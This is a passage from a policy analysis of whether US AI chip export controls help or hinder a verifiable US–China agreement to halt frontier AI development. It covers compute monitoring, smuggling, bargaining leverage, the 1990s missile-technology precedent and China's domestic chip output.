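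The countries that make chips and chipmaking machines have more to lose, because the council could cap the number of AI chips produced each year. A cap would hurt companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and their governments might want compensation or a seat on the council before agreeing.

Taiwan would be the hardest case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing doesn't accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the precedent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a member, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement with the Agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could bring inspectors into TSMC's factories without requiring China to sign a treaty alongside Taiwan.

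## Checking compliance, and how chip controls affect it

A government that stops its own AI companies, but can't tell whether its rival has done the same, may end up worse off than if it had never signed. In an invented example of a joint halt with a nine-month American lead, the United States would pay up to 20 and China would accept as little as 10. If China thinks there is an even chance that a secret American project is continuing, the relief it gets from the halt is worth 15 instead of 30. The least it will accept then rises to 25, and no deal is possible. Similarly, if American doubts halve the value the United States puts on Chinese restraint, it goes from offering up to 20 to demanding at least 5.

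Declarations alone won't remove these doubts. Scher and colleagues expect that if each country simply handed in its own chips for monitoring, the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some.

### Where a chip is and what it is doing

A denial control mainly has to track where chips go. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants any chip that leaves the United States "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to" (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Chips that stay in the country don't need a tag, because American companies may train whatever they like on them.

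A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. That is why the November rule also makes sellers look at a data centre's tenants, though it is still mostly about who the customer is.

Those enforcing a universal regime have to know what chips are being used for, because the same data centre can answer questions with an old model or train a new one that breaks the limit. They need this information about the leading state's chips too, and export licences and customs forms don't contain it.

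### From the factory to the data centre

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has the most detailed plan for collecting this information. It would first locate existing chips. Within 120 days, each member would give a joint technical body a register of its chip clusters, with their locations and serial numbers, and then update it every 90 days. Inspectors would compare the register with sales records, electricity use and existing intelligence.

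The draft counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip half as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as half. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. New chips will soon outnumber existing ones, but the existing ones still matter because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

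Inspectors would next track new production, following each chip from fabrication to installation. The chokepoints make this easier because most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three factories can run, and two or three companies dominate production of high-bandwidth memory. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving a chip, and a broken chip would still count until inspectors certified its destruction. If inspectors couldn't monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting inspectors watch former missile factories for 13 years and weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. A chip's abilities are harder to judge from the outside, although AI chips have unusually large amounts of high-bandwidth memory.

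Members would then gather their chips in declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would have fewer places to visit, and other members could shut the chips down more easily if a government broke the agreement.

Checking what the chips run is the last and hardest step. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that resembles a financial audit. The operator logs every job, inspectors verify as much of the log as they can, and the operator must then show that the unexplained chip time is too little for a banned training run.

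The draft treaty bans runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. By the treaty's own figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit, so a data centre with 10,000 of them would take about 28 hours. To show that such a data centre had done no banned runs in a year, inspectors would have to account for 99.7 per cent of its chip time.

Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs and compare the results, but they would need a computer that both governments trusted with their secrets. Another method is to connect groups of chips with cables that are fast enough for running a model but too slow for training one, since chips that are training a model together have to exchange far more data. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. Engineers could also add a tamper-resistant processor to each chip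 to record its activity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version would take less than two years to design and test, and could then be added to existing chips.

They say the vast majority of the methods in their 2024 report need years of research before anyone can use them. Until then, governments would have to make up for the missing technology by letting inspectors into the buildings.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

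The draft treaty allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, and a few old games consoles would not exceed the limit. A higher limit would let unmonitored clusters reach the banned training scale in less than two years. A lower limit would require inspectors to find even smaller clusters, when they might already struggle to find clusters of 16.

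Like a limit on training compute, this limit would have to fall as methods improved. The table shows the limit that would give the same protection if methods improved threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, or tenfold, which is Ho's best guess.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 16 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
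| 10-fold | 16 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 |

The limit would drop below a single H100 after two and a half years at the threefold rate, and after about 14 months at the tenfold rate. Lowering the limit would be easy, because the head of the technical body could do so immediately for 30 days while the United States and China decided whether to keep the change. But enforcing the lower limit would soon mean monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible. This is partly why the draft treaty also restricts research into better training methods.

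### Research that needs few chips

Inspecting large data centres would miss much of that research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 took less than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small, and the draft treaty would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored.

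Many of the 28 measures he lists therefore focus on people. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them, with someone from their own government present to prevent misconduct. Governments could also reward whistleblowers. America's financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. AI companies could have full-time auditors on site, as every American nuclear power plant has had since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only whether it contained banned research, which would protect trade secrets if both governments trusted the system. Five of the 28 measures, such as having leaders publicly condemn secret projects, don't verify anything in the usual sense.

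Inspectors could also read the code for every training run on the large clusters they monitor and look for unfamiliar methods. Finding one would suggest that somebody had done banned research, even if the original experiments had taken only a few chips. Researchers need more chips to find out which ideas are worth keeping, because many that work in small experiments fail in big ones.

Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. A secret project now needs scarce human experts as well as chips, and any of those experts might reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, it will need only chips. He expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. Inspectors would then have to check what existing models were working on, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. The 2025 draft treaty could treat the use of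 existing models as a lesser problem because models at the time didn't seem capable enough to speed up AI research substantially.

Scher guesses that banning frontier research would cut the effort going into it to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He also warns that governments could use some of these measures for political repression.

### How chip controls could help inspectors

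Scher and Thiergart say export controls can make compliance easier to check by concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to cooperate. If the controls have left China with fewer chips, inspectors would also have fewer to count there. Licence applications and the monthly reports that the November rule requires from some data centres would give inspectors a partial record of where other chips went.

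The Chip Security Act would extend this record. The Lobby's tracking page, *Chip Security Act*, shows that the bill entered the House in May 2025 and that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026. In early December, Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, but the Act was not yet law.

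The version heading into the defence bill would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the Bureau of Industry and Security would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

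An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed on-site audits and "ping-based" checks among the options. In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in four milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

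An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its own tracking software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect chips in person after delivery. The software's use shows that tracking is possible when the customer cooperates, but not how well it would catch smugglers.

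A universal regime could use this technology, but it would have to change who receives the data and which chips are checked. The software sends its data to Nvidia, whose customers can use it to show American officials where their chips are. China cannot see or check the records. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including tracking. The Chip Security Act also covers only exported chips. A universal regime would have to apply the same checks to data centres in Texas and Virginia and send the results to a body that both governments trusted.

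### Chips missing from the records

Chip controls also create a black market, and nobody knows how many chips have passed through it. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an article about a bill to reward people who report smugglers, cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Chatham House judges in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that the grey market is growing faster than enforcement.

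At the 2025 price of an H100, $800 million would buy about 25,000 chips, roughly 1,600 times the number the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities. This comparison is rough, because some of the money probably paid for other equipment and some of the chips may never have arrived.

Denial can work despite some smuggling. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that no export control is leakproof and that the aim should be to make evasion costly, risky and limited in scale. If a tenth of the chips China wants get through, China is still very short of chips. But a universal regime has to find every cluster above its limit, and a few thousand missing chips could make it fail.

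James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told The Cipher Brief that location checks could make smuggling negligible. Even if he is right, the checks wouldn't find most of the chips smugglers had already delivered. Chinese companies would be reluctant to declare those chips, because the serial numbers could help American prosecutors trace the sellers. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for anyone who came forward.

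The other gap in the records is China's own production. When Chinese companies bought most of their AI chips from Nvidia, Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer had records of nearly all of those chips. They have no records of the chips Huawei now makes in China, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories and their past production records. International inspectors did similar work after South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, using old operating records to check how much enriched uranium it had made. This took about two years, even though the South African government wanted to convince them. Any monitoring processor would also have to work with both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips.

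Suppose China would have had a million recorded chips without the controls, but instead has 300,000, of which 100,000 were smuggled or came from factories that no outsider has inspected. (These numbers are invented.) The lower total is a success if the goal is denial, and it leaves inspectors fewer chips to check. But for a universal regime, the 100,000 chips that inspectors can't account for matter more. The controls are therefore most useful to inspectors early on, while China still buys nearly all its chips legally from abroad, and become less useful as smuggling and domestic production grow.

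### Is an agreement with China "impossible to verify"?

McGuire writes that China is very unlikely to accept meaningful limits on its AI while it thinks it can catch up, and that any agreement it did accept "would be impossible to verify". Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments probably could verify many kinds of agreement, even if verification had to start very soon. None of them is neutral, since McGuire helped write the controls and Scher works for an organisation that wants a halt.

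The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions, and both sides could be right. Scher and Thiergart imagine governments that badly want an agreement and will let inspectors into their data centres. McGuire is describing today's Chinese government, which he doesn't expect to negotiate in good faith.

McGuire's claim is too sweeping if he means every possible agreement. The two governments could probably use satellites, power records and a few visits to check a promise to declare every data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. With inspectors on site, they could have some confidence that those data centres weren't training new models. His claim is much more accurate for research that needs only a few chips. Scher himself is uncertain how easy restrictions on research would be to verify. Finding small clusters and checking a chip's work without seeing its owner's secrets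 are technical problems that more research might solve, but falling training costs make both harder each year.

McGuire's remedy suggests that he sees the main obstacle as political. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes him as saying that the goals of talks should include AI safety agreements that limit China's development of AI, with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He thinks "maximum pressure" could make China willing to negotiate seriously. Pressure might persuade Beijing to admit inspectors, but it won't help them find a hidden cluster. If he expects agreements to work after a pressure campaign, he must think governments could verify them once China cooperated.

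The United States would also have to cooperate. Its military and intelligence agencies run data centres that they would not want Chinese inspectors to enter. The draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, but China would want the same treatment for its own military, and sensitive sites are where each government most suspects the other of cheating.

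## Can chip controls be traded for an agreement?

The controls complicate inspections, but they could still help US negotiators, who could offer to lift them. People who defend the controls for this reason argue that governments disarm as part of a treaty, not before talks begin. They say that if the United States first gave China equal computing power, China would be well placed to race and would have little reason to accept a halt. With the controls in place, China would remain in a race it is losing if it refused an agreement.

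Critics of this argument think the United States already has plenty of leverage over China, but that the two governments lack trust in each other. Tightening the controls adds leverage but reduces trust. The critics also point out that the Biden administration never meant the controls as a step towards a joint halt. The original intent matters mostly because it affects what Beijing believes, since a government can bargain away a restriction regardless of why it imposed it.

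### Four conditions

A control gives the leader leverage only if:

1. the rival wants it lifted;
2. the rival can't soon replace what it denies;
3. the rival believes the leader would lift it in return for compliance;
4. the rival believes the leader would bring it back after cheating.

The first three multiply together. Suppose access to the best American chips is worth *v* a year to China, China needs *n* years to make equally good ones, and it puts the probability that Washington would keep its word at *p*. The offer is then worth about *p* × *v* × *n*. If *v* is 10, *n* is 4 and *p* is a half, the offer is worth 20. In the earlier invented example of a joint halt with a nine-month American lead, China wanted at least 10 to sign, so this offer would be enough. If China needed only one year to replace the chips, the offer would be worth 5, which is too little.

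Tightening the controls can therefore reduce leverage. Suppose a new restriction raises *v* from 10 to 12, because China has more to regain, but lowers *p* from 50 to 30 per cent, because China doubts that Washington will ever relent. The offer falls from 20 to about 14. If *p* had fallen only to 45 per cent, the offer would have risen to about 22. Much of the dispute is about this trade-off. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows the value of *p*.

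The fourth condition matters after the signing. Suppose China could gain 15 by cheating and expects an even chance that Washington would catch it and cut off its chips. At the start, China has four years of access to lose, worth 40, so it expects to lose 20 by cheating and has a reason to comply. A year later, the remaining access is worth 30 and the expected loss has fallen to 15. From then on, China would gain more by cheating than it expects to lose. Access to chips might therefore be enough to get an agreement signed but not to sustain it for long. Washington also can't take back chips it has already delivered.

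China seems to want the controls lifted. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) quotes Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, as saying that export controls upset Beijing more than practically anything except perhaps Taiwan. But some Chinese companies benefit from them. The day after Washington announced the November rule, shares in the AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell more than 6 per cent, while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 9 per cent.

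Which chips Washington offers also matters. Beijing had avoided the H200 to develop its own industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. To interest Beijing, Washington might have to offer the things it most wants to keep, its newest chips or the machines that make them.

### Pressure first, limits later

McGuire sees three ways to get a serious agreement with China. Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope that it behaves well. It could wait for an AI scare as bad as the Cuban Missile Crisis. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", closing every loophole in the controls until the gap is so wide that Beijing sees American AI as a profound danger. He favours the last option because he expects that Beijing would then want negotiations, even if they put only modest limits on American AI. He also expects that Beijing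 would be more likely to keep its promises, fearing that better American models would help Washington detect cheating and retaliate.

McGuire wants to keep the chip controls out of the talks. He argues that the two countries shouldn't help each other build advanced AI, just as the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons. His plan relies on China's fear of the American lead and offers China a limit on American AI rather than access to chips, so it doesn't need the third condition.

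McGuire explains why a frightened China would sign an agreement, but says much less about why a confident United States would. With a 24-month lead in the earlier table, Washington expected to win outright and wanted a lot in return for stopping. If the lead is also growing, the United States can expect better terms next year, so it always has a reason to put off signing. McGuire does identify one interest the United States would still have with a large lead, which is keeping AI-designed biological weapons from terrorists. That might persuade Washington to restrict the release of certain models, but Washington wouldn't need to restrict what American companies build.

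The Cold War gives his assumption some support. In 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, even though the United States had six or seven times as many nuclear warheads by the usual estimates. So a country that is far ahead can accept a limit on itself. But the treaty allowed both countries to keep testing underground and didn't limit the size of their arsenals. They didn't cap their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in numbers. This record fits "modest constraints" quite well and gives little reason to expect a country that is far ahead to accept more.

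A large lead could also make it easier for the United States to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American work. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. But this also suggests that Washington could slow down without an agreement. It would then remain free to speed up again, and China would have no promise to rely on.

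Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't agree to pace AI development if that leaves it permanently in second place. Like McGuire, they favour pressure, but they want to use the threat of throttling trade to get a mutual deal. The difference matters because a threat works better when the other side finds the terms acceptable.

### Slowing down behind the controls

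Dario Amodei wants American companies to slow down and chip controls to tighten. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps, which needn't come strictly in order. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

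Amodei offers China no easing of the controls in the meantime. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wants it to act against smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centres. According to NDTV, he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", which is very close to what Sullivan said in 2022.

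Amodei seems to see the controls mainly as a way for American companies to slow down without being overtaken. That is a sensible use for them, but it makes them harder to trade. If Washington lifted them in return for China's signature, it would lose the lead that had made slowing down acceptable. It could safely give up that lead only if inspectors could confirm that China had slowed down too.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese developers. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open-source models. That interest doesn't make Amodei wrong, and his plan would slow Anthropic too. The company had argued for a larger lead before he called for a slowdown. In May 2026 it said a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to work with Chinese experts on AI safety.

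Chinese reactions suggest the opposite. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei openly wants to slow China down while accepting that pacing AI would eventually require cooperation with China. Beijing risks little by protesting, so the ministry's statement isn't strong evidence that talks would fail. Still, Xiang's complaint points to a difficulty with the third condition. If the declared aim is the largest possible lead, China has little reason to think good behaviour would end the controls.

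Congress could make it harder to trade chip controls for an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei, in his sequel published in November, endorsed three bills that would tighten the controls. They include the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. That would stop a president from giving up the country's leverage for too little in return, but it would also make a president's promise of chips in exchange for an agreement less believable.

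### Is the bargaining chip losing its value?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, an April 2026 critique from the London think tank Chatham House, is about whether the controls can hold China back. Despite its title, it doesn't examine trading them for a safety agreement, but its reasons for doubting the controls would also make them less valuable in such a trade. Smuggling gives China some of what Washington would be offering, and better algorithms let Chinese developers do more with the chips they have. The advantage also increasingly goes to whoever puts AI to use fastest, which may not require the largest models or the best chips.

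Smuggling clearly lowers the value of the offer. The argument about more efficient algorithms is weaker, because a developer who gets more out of each chip usually still wants more chips. The point about putting AI to use may even count against Chatham House's conclusion, because using AI across a whole economy takes many chips. The value of the offer probably depends most on a separate factor, how soon China could replace American chips.

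Chatham House would rather have governments add other controls, such as limiting training compute, restricting who can query advanced models and how much, and checking the identity of cloud customers. It wants the United States and its allies to coordinate these controls, since companies could otherwise exploit gaps between countries. Negotiators could also use them. Washington could offer access to a model running on an American company's computers and withdraw that access within minutes, whereas a chip stays with the buyer.

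It also criticises Washington for changing its mind so often that allied governments can't plan. The same unpredictability lowers *p* for Beijing. A promise to lift the controls has to hold through changes of president, and the rules on which chips China may buy have already gone back and forth within a single presidency.

### Minerals and money

The United States could also use up its leverage on something other than safety. Its decision to allow H200 sales brought in money but no Chinese promise about AI. Sullivan called the decision "nuts" and said the United States was "literally handing away our advantage". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) quotes him but disagrees, arguing in February that progress had stalled, so strict controls would mostly cost American companies sales. That premise looks much weaker now, because by September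 Amodei was describing AI as "advancing drastically faster" since the summer. A government that believes AI has stalled can reasonably sell its chips for money, but one that expects superintelligence would be giving up something it may want to trade later.

The truce of October 2025 is a clearer test. In late September, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. China responded on 9 October with sweeping new controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, missiles and electronics. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the ownership rule for a year and cut some tariffs, but kept its limits on Nvidia's best chips. China suspended its new controls and a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

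According to The Business Times, the truce also depended on an unspoken understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as shipments of the minerals continued.

So Beijing was willing to give up something valuable to stop the controls from growing. Even a promise not to tighten them can be useful in a negotiation. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV a year later that stopping the "spiral" of export controls was very important for China. But the United States mainly got a renewed supply of minerals that China had just threatened to restrict. Each government used its controls to get relief from the other's, and neither got any commitment on AI. Washington could still offer to lift the older chip controls in return for an AI commitment, but it had already traded its promise not to tighten controls for minerals.

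The truce also weakened the fourth condition, because it showed how much China could hurt the United States in return. If China broke an AI agreement and Washington brought back the controls, China could cut off rare earths. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully" for this reason, and that America's AI boom relies on many data centre components from China.

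The rule of November 2026 may have given Washington much more to offer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting data centres abroad, The Business Times reports. If the United States enforces the rule well, China will want that access back. The rule also showed that Washington would tighten controls even when it risked losing minerals.

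Beijing, however, saw the restrictions as a broken promise. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that such measures "run counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides". American officials complained that rare-earth magnets weren't arriving as fast or in the quantities they expected. When an understanding is tacit, neither government can easily prove that the other broke it first.

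A threat to restore controls influences a rival only if the rival can avoid them by behaving well. The November rule was not a response to China breaching an AI commitment, because no such commitment existed. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Trump often takes or threatens technology measures against Beijing just before meeting Xi. If China faces new restrictions whatever it does, it loses little by cheating.

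### Missile promises for satellite launches

The United States has tried this kind of trade before. In the 1990s it wanted China to stop selling missiles and missile technology to Pakistan and Iran. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of missile suppliers, began in 1987 without China. Its guidelines restrict sales of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of their parts and technology.

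American officials considered launches of American satellites a key incentive for China to control its missile exports. China had started a business launching foreign satellites on its rockets, and after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, each launch of an American satellite required a presidential waiver. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, counts nine waivers in three years under President George H. W. Bush and 11 in President Clinton's first five years.

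In June 1991 the United States banned sales of satellite parts and high-speed computers to China because China had secretly delivered missile launchers to Pakistan, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Secretary of State James Baker negotiated the outline of a deal that November, but it took three more months to complete, partly because China didn't want to put its nonproliferation promise in writing. Washington restored China's access to advanced computers in return for that promise, which is the same basic exchange now under discussion for AI.

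| Date | China's promise | American concession | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | To follow the regime's guidelines | Lifted the ban on satellite parts and fast computers | New sanctions in August 1993, over missile technology for Pakistan |
| October 1994 | To abide by the guidelines | Lifted the 1993 sanctions | No known sales of the most restricted missiles, but disputed sales of parts and know-how |
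| November 2000 | Not to help other countries build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and to publish an export control list | Waived sanctions for past sales to Pakistan and Iran, and resumed launch licensing | New sanctions in September 2001, and a published control list in August 2002 |

China evidently wanted what Washington was withholding, so the first condition held. It also couldn't easily replace American customers, because so many of the world's commercial satellites contained American parts. The trade did produce some restraint. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials agreed that China hadn't sold missiles in the regime's top category after its 1994 pledge, though they disputed how well it had kept the rest of its promise.

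The fourth condition was weaker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that China apparently broke both of its earlier promises, citing reports of missile technology transfers to Pakistan. The sanctions did return, but Washington lifted the 1991 ban after about eight months and the 1993 sanctions after about 14, each time in exchange for another promise, so China could reasonably expect any punishment to be short. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) describes a third round of the same exchange. Republican congressman Christopher Cox objected that the administration had traded a waiver for a vague promise that China might not keep, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Skip Sanctions After China Arms Vow*.

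China also had reason to doubt that the president could deliver what he offered. In 1998, the Arms Control Association reported, the Clinton administration offered to support China's membership in the regime, issue a blanket waiver for satellite launches and allow more of them. In return, China would adopt full export controls on missile technology and end all help for Iran's ground-to-ground missiles. But the same year, a congressional committee led by Cox was investigating whether China had gained military technology from the launches and other sources. Congress moved satellite licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department, effective March 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *China* dates the last launch waiver to 1998.

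China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004 but never became a member. The group admits newcomers only by consensus. After that year's meeting in Seoul, an American official told the Arms Control Association, "They're not there yet," citing concerns about China's export controls and behaviour. The United States had imposed proliferation sanctions on eight Chinese companies in the weeks before the meeting. Members avoided active discussion of the application in 2005, according to SpaceNews. In 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* still listed it as under review.

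The missile regime's members may have been right to refuse China, since a country that kept selling missile parts could have used its vote to block stricter rules. The Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* recounts that the Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China in 2004 and that critics later objected to China's plans for more reactors in Pakistan. But after the missile regime refused it, China was following rules it had no part in writing. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* notes that the regime is a set of guidelines, so China's missile sales hadn't broken any treaty.

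### Making the controls an entry fee

Export controls can give a rival a reason to join an agreement only if joining would end them, as with the trade limits of the Chemical Weapons Convention. For AI chips, Washington would have to publish terms that China could meet, which the current rules lack. The terms might include declaring its large clusters, admitting inspectors and keeping training runs below a limit that also applied to American companies.

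The shared limit matters less if the agreement covers only what each country gives to others. China's missile promises restricted its exports but not its own arsenal, and Washington could obtain some restraint without limiting American missiles. The United States might similarly use chips to persuade China not to share models that can design pathogens. Offering chips is unlikely to persuade China to stop developing AI while the United States continues, because no quantity of American chips would protect China from American superintelligence.

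Washington's promise would be more believable if Congress approved the terms in advance, including the steps for lifting the controls. This would be difficult because Democrats planned to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress met in January, as NDTV reported in November 2026. But without that approval, China would be relying on the kind of presidential offer that failed in 1998.

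Lifting the controls in stages would reduce the risk for both sides. Washington could release more chips after each successful round of inspections. It could start by letting Chinese companies rent computing in other countries, because cutting off a customer's access is much easier than recovering a chip. The November rule blocked much of this renting, but the Bureau could allow it again by granting licences to Chinese companies that met the agreed terms. China would dislike depending on computers that Washington could switch off, so it would probably want to own some of the chips from an early stage.

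Washington would also have to keep these controls out of its other disputes with China. If it reimposed them over tariffs or rare earths, China would lose its reason to comply with the AI agreement. Washington would have to make the offer while China still needed American chips, which is when American officials have the most to lose by selling them.

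## Do chip controls speed China's self-sufficiency?

Withholding American chips gives China a reason to make its own. If it succeeds, Washington loses its chokepoint, and other countries gain a second supplier that any later regime would have to include. In spring 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that the United States was hastening China's rise in chips instead of slowing it. A few months later, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) called the controls a temporary head start at best.

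The charge that chip controls speed China's self-sufficiency conflates three claims: that China's chip industry is becoming self-sufficient, that American controls caused this, and that lifting them would reverse it. The evidence for each is quite different.

### A large share of a small supply

Chinese chipmakers are winning their home market. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* cites a projection by TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, that Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026. Foreign suppliers' share would fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that the company expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion.

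Yet China makes far less AI computing power than US firms do. McGuire puts its 2026 production at about 2 per cent of theirs and, on generous assumptions, Huawei's at 4 per cent of Nvidia's. He defends the controls, but Epoch AI reached a similar figure for Huawei by estimating how much memory the company could get. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Since Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, that comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million, or just under 4 per cent.

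Both sets of figures can be right, because market share is a fraction of total sales. If foreign sales in China roughly halved and Chinese companies sold no more chips than before, the foreign share would still drop from 34 to 21 per cent, and customers would have fewer chips. But Chinese output did grow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024.

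The shares also depend on what analysts count. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* gives Nvidia a much larger share for 2025 than TrendForce gives all foreign suppliers together. Market figures also probably miss most smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. In October 2026, ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* put Chinese-designed chips in China at about a million H100-equivalents, with almost another million available to Chinese companies in foreign data centres. By these rough estimates, Chinese chips supply less than two-fifths of the computing power available to Chinese developers, and counting the chips they bought legally from Nvidia would lower that share further.

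Many of Huawei's chips aren't fully Chinese either. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the 1.5 million use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory that a Chinese company could supply, and the remaining 510,000 need foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. The companies had more than 10 million stacks of it before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

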